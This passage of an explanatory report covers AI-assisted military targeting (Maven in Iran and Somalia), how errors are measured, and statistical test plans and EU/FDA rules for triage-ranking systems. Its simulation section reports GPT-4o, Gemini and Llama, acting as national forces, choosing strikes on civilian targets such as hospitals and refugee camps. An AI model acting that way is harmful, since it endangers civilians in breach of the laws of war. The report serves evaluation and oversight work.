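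Officials mostly describe Maven's benefits in terms of speed. It helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS says the 24-hour total was ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These figures don't measure how many targets were wrong.

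The effect of a ranking also depends on how fast planners can strike. If they nominate 1,000 targets and can strike 100 before the situation changes, the order decides which 100. If they can strike all 1,000, the order affects only when they strike each one, and they will strike a mistaken nomination however low it ranks.

The worst known error of the war seems to have come from the underlying data. On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people. According to Defense One, the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but was fenced off from it between 2013 and 2016, a change that US intelligence apparently missed. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that new technology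 was unlikely to have caused the error. A ranking model given the same outdated record could not have identified the building as a school.

### A simulation of wartime decisions

The most relevant public experiment tests which targets language models choose when they control a country's forces. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and Llama-3.1. In each, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each copy could take up to three of 30 actions, from sending messages to bombing a hospital. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran each model ten times in each region.

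Drinkall counted strikes on civilian targets, such as refugee camps, and on dual-use targets, such as power stations. Deliberate strikes on civilian targets violate the laws of war, while strikes on dual-use targets can be lawful.

| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
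| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The six copies could take up to 252 actions in total per simulation, so strikes on civilian targets were rare but not exceptional. The study also estimated how many civilians each strike would harm by averaging three historical attacks on similar targets, which gave 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average estimate per strike on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

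In a counterfactual test that changed only the region, differences were "rarely significant". Region had no significant effect on strikes against civilian targets. Two models struck more dual-use targets outside the South China Sea, with Gemini striking 1.8 times as many in the Middle East. With only ten runs per combination, the study could easily have missed smaller differences.

Drinkall acknowledges that half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression, and that the experiment had no human baseline. More importantly for ranking, the experiment tested choices in simulated crises, not the ordering of a retrieved list. The options were also clearly labelled, so a model that bombed "Civilian Hospital" had been told what it was, whereas in Minab the record itself was wrong. The experiment can test whether a model is willing to attack civilians, but not whether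 it would recognise them in ambiguous records.

### Early Maven in Somalia

In November 2026, Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published an analysis of US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. The analysis concerns earlier tools that used computer vision to find objects in drone footage, not language models that rank targets. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row is calculated from those counts.

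| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

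The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The military no longer needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be safe, and lower-ranking commanders could approve strikes. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. Maven may also have contributed by finding more targets, and deaths per strike would not measure this part of its effect.

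The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading, but the comparison could not have detected a modest improvement. Separating Maven's effect from that of the looser rules would require knowing which strikes used it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that.

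The article includes no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told the reporters that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The military generally maintains that people make the decisions, with advice from AI. Klare quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, as saying that AI tools help leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House maintains that all 13,000 targets in Iran were legitimate.

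### Why errors are hard to measure

The US military may not know which of its strikes involved AI. In February 2024, US forces hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped identify them. The military later accepted that it had killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A spokesperson first told reporters there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

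The outcomes of strikes are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. Both died in a single strike in April 2018. Airwars counted at least 79 civilian deaths in just the two years after Maven's arrival. Using Airwars' count of 153 strikes, the share that harmed no civilians would be more than 99% by the military's figures and less than 80% by Airwars'. A model's measured error rate would therefore depend heavily on which source the tester used for labels.

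Official information is becoming scarcer. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also cut civilian protection staff and scrapped a records database.

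A strike can also appear to confirm the nomination that led to it. After the strike in April 2018, Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later, it acknowledged that a woman and a child were among the dead (The Intercept, 2019). Amnesty International, which interviewed 150 people about strikes in Somalia, found no sign that the command investigated on the ground.

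Suppose the military strikes 100 people whom a model scored 0.95, and 80 of them are fighters. If investigators discover only 5 of the 20 mistakes, the records list 95 correct nominations, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Training on those records would teach it to keep giving high scores to people like the 15 non-fighters the investigators missed, much as a security model can learn to repeat analysts' mistakes.

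Later surveillance may show that some of the people the military did not strike were dangerous, but for most, nobody learns whether the low rank was right, so nobody can calculate a reliable miss rate. It is even harder to judge whether targets were ranked in the right order. To know whether a radar station should have ranked above a command post, a tester would need to know what would have happened if the military had struck them in the opposite order.

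There seems to be no public test of whether input order, wording or a commander's hypothesis changes the ranking of a target list. The effect of a hypothesis is especially important to test because the targeting process Defense One describes begins with a commander asking for options in a specific scenario. Researchers could test for these effects on invented targets by changing one factor at a time, without secret records or known outcomes.

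## How to test a ranking system before use

The usual case for putting a ranking model into service makes five claims:

1. The model ranks well on a benchmark.
2. The benchmark resembles the intended use.
3. A good average ranking means few serious misses.
4. A ranking that stays the same from run to run is correct.
5. A human reviewer will catch the remaining errors.

The conclusion that the system is safe needs all five, and each of them can fail while the others hold.

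### Checking the first four claims

A high benchmark score may mean only that the benchmark is easy. On ALERT-BENCH, a filter using two detection rules would have outperformed every language-model system. Testers should therefore try simple methods on the same data, such as sorting by arrival time or by the severity level that existing software assigns. If one of them does nearly as well, the benchmark can't show what the model adds.

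A benchmark resembles the intended use if it has the same question, the same mix of cases, and only the information that would be available at the time of the decision. The best-known triage result for GPT-4 did not meet the last two conditions, because the sample was artificially balanced and the model was given notes that doctors had written after triage.

A good average can hide serious misses, both within a list and across lists. A ranking can score 0.967 on a single list even though staff never open a third of the critical items. Across 1,000 lists, if a new model raises nDCG@10 by 0.01 on 990 and lowers it by 0.3 on the other ten, the average still rises by about 0.007, even if the model misses a critical patient on each of those ten. Frohmann and colleagues recommend that comparisons report both ranking quality and what a threshold keeps.

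Disagreement between repeated runs puts a minimum on a system's error rate. If two runs disagree on 10% of decisions to open or close an item, one run must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least 5%. Perfect agreement doesn't show that the system is accurate, because both runs can make the same mistakes.

### What a human reviewer can catch

Reviewers can fail by never opening a low-ranked item, or by opening it and accepting the model's judgment too readily. If analysts open only 50 of 1,000 alerts, they will miss every attack among the other 950, however careful they are.

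Relying too much on a system's output is called *automation bias*. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter criticises the common view that human oversight solves the problem. Walter notes that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

People who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice when it fails, so a better model can get weaker supervision and more urgent cases can be missed overall. Suppose a model misses 10% of urgent cases, and wary reviewers find half of those, leaving 5%. A better model misses only 6%, but reviewers trust it and find just a tenth of those, leaving 5.4%.

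No published experiment seems to measure how often staff find an urgent item that a language model has ranked low. The closest field evidence comes from a study of the emergency department tool that recommends a triage level. Nurses who used it still missed about one in six patients who needed critical care. But the tool rates patients one at a time, so the study can't show whether staff neglect the bottom of a list.

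A hospital or company can run its own test of how the model's ranking affects reviewers by adding cases with known answers to practice lists. Each urgent case should appear near the top for some reviewers and near the bottom for others. Reviewers are neglecting low-ranked cases if they don't open the urgent case when it is near the bottom. If they open it but call it urgent less often than when it is near the top, they are deferring to the ranking.

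### A test plan

The tests below go from cheap to expensive, so a poor system can fail before it comes near real patients or alerts:

1. Fix the decision and the cut-off.
2. Label cases without the model's help.
3. Measure the miss rate at the cut-off.
4. Vary input order, wording, the user's hypothesis and personal attributes, first separately and then together.
5. Check calibration on local data.
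6. Compare the system with current practice.
7. Run it silently beside current practice.
8. After launch, audit items below the cut-off and retest after every change.

The decision needs to be specific enough that testers can count errors. "Nurses open the first 20 messages by noon, and the rest wait until the next day" is specific enough, but "prioritise urgent messages" is not. The organisation should also set the highest acceptable miss rate before anyone sees the results.

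Some misses come from the cut-off and not from the ranking. If $U$ items are urgent and staff can open $k$, even a perfect ranking has a miss rate of

$$\frac{\max(0,\; U-k)}{U}.$$

If 30 urgent messages arrive and staff have time to open only 20, even a perfect ranking leaves one third of them unopened. The test should therefore include busy days and report these unavoidable misses separately, because only more staff or more time can reduce them.

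Labels should come from experts who don't see the model's ranking, or from later outcomes, and they must cover the whole list. Suppose a model catches 80 of 100 urgent cases and closes 20, and the organisation later learns about only five of those 20. The organisation's records will show five misses among 85 known cases, a miss rate of 6%, when the true rate is 20%. Experts should label the hardest cases independently of each other, and the tester should report how often they disagree instead of forcing a single label on every case.

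### How many urgent cases are enough?

If a system's true miss rate is $p$, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent urgent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a perfect test result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no misses among $n$ urgent cases, the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. With no misses among 100 urgent cases, the true rate could still be about 3%. Showing that it is under 1% takes about 300 urgent cases with no misses. If 2% of items are urgent, a random sample needs about 15,000 items to contain that many.

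The approximation is too pessimistic for very small samples, but those are uninformative anyway. One triage guide for security alerts caught all five threats in a test, but its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

Each miss in the test raises the number of cases needed to show a miss rate under 1%:

| Misses in the test | Urgent cases needed | Items needed if 2% are urgent |
|---|---|---|
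| 0 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 | 473 | about 23,700 |
| 2 | 628 | about 31,400 |
| 3 | 773 | about 38,700 |

The organisation has to choose the row before testing. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. The smallest test is hard to pass, even for a system with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit. Such a system has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 urgent cases without a miss. A good system is more likely to pass a larger test that allows a few misses.

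These numbers assume that the cases are independent. A hundred alerts from one attack are closer to one case than to a hundred. If urgent items come in groups of size $m$, and $\rho$ measures how strongly errors within a group go together (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If 300 attack alerts come in groups of ten with a within-group correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, they are equivalent to only 55 independent cases, so even with zero misses the true miss rate could be over 5%. Similarly, if a test of 300 urgent patients includes only 30 who need an interpreter, zero misses among those 30 can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10% for such patients.

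A tester can reduce the labelling work by collecting known urgent cases from old records instead of sampling from all items. These cases are good for measuring how often the system misses urgent items, but they leave out any that the organisation never recognised. The tester also needs a separate sample of ordinary cases to measure how many harmless items staff would have to open.

### Changes that add up

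Changing one feature at a time shows which bias affects the ranking, but it can miss errors that occur only when two changes are combined. Suppose staff see every message that scores at least 2.0, and an urgent message normally scores 2.6. Appearing late in the input lowers its score by 0.3, and a phrase expressing doubt lowers it by 0.4. Either change alone leaves the message above the cut-off, at 2.3 or 2.2. Together they lower it to 1.9, so staff don't see the message.

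A tester could use two input orders, two wordings, three versions of the user's statement (no hypothesis, a hypothesis, or the opposite hypothesis) and two versions of a personal attribute. Changing one feature at a time takes six versions of each list, including the baseline. Testing every combination takes 24 (2 × 2 × 3 × 2). If that is too many, the tester can run a random selection of the 24 for each list and estimate the effects across lists.

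Before the test, experts should decide which changes to the input should not affect the ranking. The tester should also repeat some identical inputs to measure noise.

Detecting a bias in one direction takes more cases than detecting instability. Suppose words that express doubt push 3% of urgent patients below the cut-off and lift 1% above it, so 4% flip. The tester needs about 29 flips to have an 80% chance of detecting this imbalance at the usual 5% significance level. That takes about 725 urgent patients, and more if some of the flips are noise.

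### How many shuffles?

Each new input order requires another model call, so a tester might try only two orders and assume that lists with a stable ranking will stay stable in others. Du (2026) tested this assumption in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*, using Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on 1,113 film lists and 339 short-video lists. Each list had 20 items, and each model ranked it in eight fixed input orders.

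To measure instability, Du gave each item in the top ten a weight that falls with rank, as in nDCG, and gave all other items 0. If $x_s$ is the set of weights from order $s$ and $\bar{x}$ is their average, the instability over $m$ orders is

$$V_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{s=1}^{m} \lVert x_s - \bar{x} \rVert^2.$$

Du measured this on two orders and checked how well it predicted instability on four others. The table gives the rank correlation across lists, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is none. The last column gives the correlation when the four orders used for checking include the original two.

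| Model and lists | Four new orders | Two new and two reused orders |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, films | 0.104 | 0.703 |
| Qwen, videos | 0.102 | 0.680 |
| Mistral, films | 0.281 | 0.718 |
| Mistral, videos | −0.061 | 0.600 |

The high correlations in the last column come largely from using the same measurements twice. If $A$ and $B$ are two pairs of orders, with average weights $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the instability over all four is

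$$V_4 = \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}V_2(B) + \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

Half of the original measurement is therefore part of the result it is supposed to predict. Du found the same pattern on lists taken directly from a search system, so the specially constructed lists don't explain it.

Measuring instability on four orders instead of two did not reliably raise the correlation. It rose from 0.281 to 0.423 for Mistral on films, but the gain for Qwen on films was too small to distinguish from chance. On videos, the correlation fell to 0.045 for Qwen and stayed near zero for Mistral.

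Instability also failed to predict when combining several orders would improve a ranking, although it correlated with how far the combined ranking moved from the original (0.14 to 0.43). Du judged improvement by whether popular and less popular items got attention in proportion to their relevance. On average, combining four orders brought the film rankings closer to that standard but took the video rankings further from it. When Du used instability to decide which lists should get extra runs, another method did at least as well in 7 of 12 settings without using more model calls.

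The study doesn't establish how many shuffles are enough. It tested only two small, older models on recommendations, and a stronger model or a triage list could behave differently. But it does give testers a way to check their own system. They can shuffle each list in a sample at least eight times, split the shuffles into two halves with no orders in common, measure instability separately on each half, and see whether the results agree. If they don't, the system shouldn't use instability to choose which lists a person checks.

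Estimating the average flip rate is easier, because errors on individual lists cancel out. With $L$ lists and $m$ pairs of orders per list, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{L} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Lm},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between lists and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between pairs of orders within a list. If both standard deviations are 0.2, comparing 1,000 lists twice each gives a standard error of 0.008. Comparing 100 lists 20 times each costs the same and gives 0.02. For an average, more lists are therefore better than more shuffles.

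For a particular urgent patient, only more shuffles improve the chance of finding out whether the order can push them below the cut-off. If that happens in 5% of orders, ten random shuffles have a 40% chance of revealing it, and 59 have a 95% chance. 300 urgent patients tested in 59 orders each still count as 300 cases in the 3/n calculation, not 17,700. Random shuffles also don't show the worst case, which matters if an attacker can influence the order.

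### Calibration and current practice

Testers need to use local cases to check calibration near the cut-off and among the items that software will close. Suppose a model gives thousands of alerts a score of 0.01. A random sample of 300 would contain about three attacks if the scores are calibrated, but about nine if the true frequency is 3%. If the scores need rescaling, testers should fit the correction on one set of cases and check it on another.

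Testers should compare a new system with current practice, which also misses urgent cases, by giving both the same cases. The table shows an invented result for 300 urgent patients.

| | Staff catch | Staff miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model catches | 250 | 30 |
| Model misses | 12 | 8 |

The model misses 20 patients (6.7%) and staff miss 38 (12.7%), but replacing staff with the model would miss 12 patients whom staff now catch. If all 12 have the same condition, the hospital should find out why before going further. Treating patients as urgent when either staff or the model rates them urgent would leave only eight misses but cause more false alarms.

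### Running silently

A silent run applies the system to live cases while staff work as usual without seeing its ranking. This tests the system on the real mix of cases and reveals ordinary software failures, such as missing records. The system's mistakes can't harm anyone during the run, and its ranking can't influence the outcomes later used as labels.

The 3/n calculation also determines how long the test must run. If an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and 2% need critical care, it sees four such patients a day and needs 75 days to reach 300. A small clinic might need years, so it would have to pool its results with those of similar clinics.

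Staff never see the list during a silent run, so the run can't show whether they would defer to the ranking. Testing that requires practice lists with inserted cases, followed by a limited launch in which people still read everything below the cut-off.

### Retesting after a change

A new model version, prompt, search step, tie-breaking rule or cut-off can change which errors the system makes, even if its average score improves. The system should therefore use a fixed model version, and the tester should run the old and new versions of the system on the same cases and read every urgent case whose decision changed.

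If a team uses the same cases to choose the best version of a system and to test it, the a chosen version will tend to look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts that each miss 1% of urgent cases in the long run, and that their errors are independent. There is a 63% chance that at least one prompt will catch all 300 urgent cases in a test set. The team should choose a prompt on one set of cases and keep another set for the final test.

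### Auditing what nobody opens

After launch, staff need to check a random sample of closed items to find any that the model wrongly ranked below the cut-off. Reviewers should see the sample mixed with items from above the cut-off, without the model's scores, so that they don't assume the closed items are harmless.

A small sample can reveal a very high miss rate but can't prove that the rate is low. Suppose a system closes 9,000 alerts a day, and the alerts it escalates contain 180 real attacks. The table shows what an audit of the closed alerts can rule out, with 95% confidence, if it finds no attacks.

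| Closed alerts audited | Attacks that could remain among the 9,000 | Possible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90 | 33% |
| 3,000 | 9 | 5% |

To show that the miss rate is under 1%, the team would have to audit about 15,000 closed alerts. That is more than the system closes in a day, so collecting them would take several days or weeks. If the system changes during that time, the audit has to start again.

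Sampling more heavily just below the cut-off finds more errors for the same work, but every closed item needs some chance of selection. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of auditing item $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the item turns out to be urgent and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of misses is

$$\sum_{i \in \text{audited}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

If auditors open 20% of the items just below the cut-off and 2.5% of those further down, each urgent item they find in the first group stands for five, and each one in the second group stands for 40. Finding even one in the second group is therefore a strong warning, though the estimate of how many urgent items the system missed is imprecise until auditors find several.

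### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classifies as *high-risk*. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to dates that depend on the type of system.

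| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Emergency triage system that is high-risk through Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Triage system that is a medical device and needs approval from an independent assessor | 2 August 2028 |
| System already in use before its date | Only after significant changes to its design |
| System already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |
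| System used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | Never, because the Act does not cover it |

The second row matters because much triage software may count as a medical device. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines mention this possibility. A separate proposal would move the AI requirements for medical devices into the EU's medical-device rules, so this date could matter less than it seems.

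A system can be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. In *Essential Services*, the European Commission considers software high-risk if it identifies life-threatening emergencies among waiting calls and alerts a human call-taker, who decides what to do. The Commission also lists software that prioritises patients in emergency departments without performing a clinical assessment.

Annex III does not list security-alert triage, so most of it probably falls outside the high-risk category, though a tool could be high-risk as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure. The military exclusion covers exclusively military uses, so a company that sells the same model to hospitals must still meet the rules for hospital use.

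Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to document their test procedures, how they measure accuracy and robustness, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and accuracy for specific groups. They must also explain why their performance measures suit the system, and keep dated and signed test reports. A provider that reported only nDCG for a triage tool would have trouble meeting these requirements. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no maximum miss rate, so someone still has to choose one.

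Technical standards could fill part of this gap, but most aren't ready. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it concerns quality management.

The Act also addresses automation bias. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it, and override its output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight is meant especially for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. Oversight is therefore no substitute for meeting those requirements. Article 14 does not specify what share of errors a reviewer must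 catch.

### US medical-device policy

In the United States, the main question for a hospital triage system is whether it is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software a 2016 law excludes from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, and the agency issued another version on 29 January. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and is not binding.

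Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the January 29 version, lists four conditions. Software is not a device if it meets all of them:

- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports health professionals' decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

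A triage model could meet the first condition if it reads a single blood pressure result, but not if it analyses a continuous heart tracing. The last condition may be harder for a language model to meet, because its written reasons can leave out what changed the ranking. For example, none of 1,983 explanations in the experiment on race labels mentioned race. A professional who reads such an explanation hasn't reviewed the real basis for the recommendation.

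The FDA is also more likely to regulate a system used for urgent decisions. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event from ordinary clinical data. If the same software predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, which is more like emergency triage, it remains a device and a focus of oversight.

It is still unclear when triage software counts as a medical device. The National Law Review notes that the FDA's 2026 guidance removed most of the language that automatically treated software for time-critical decisions as a device, but kept it in at least one place. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* adds that on 7 January the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. A hospital therefore can't assume that the FDA has reviewed a triage model's miss rate, and should ask the vendor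 how many urgent cases any advertised figure is based on.
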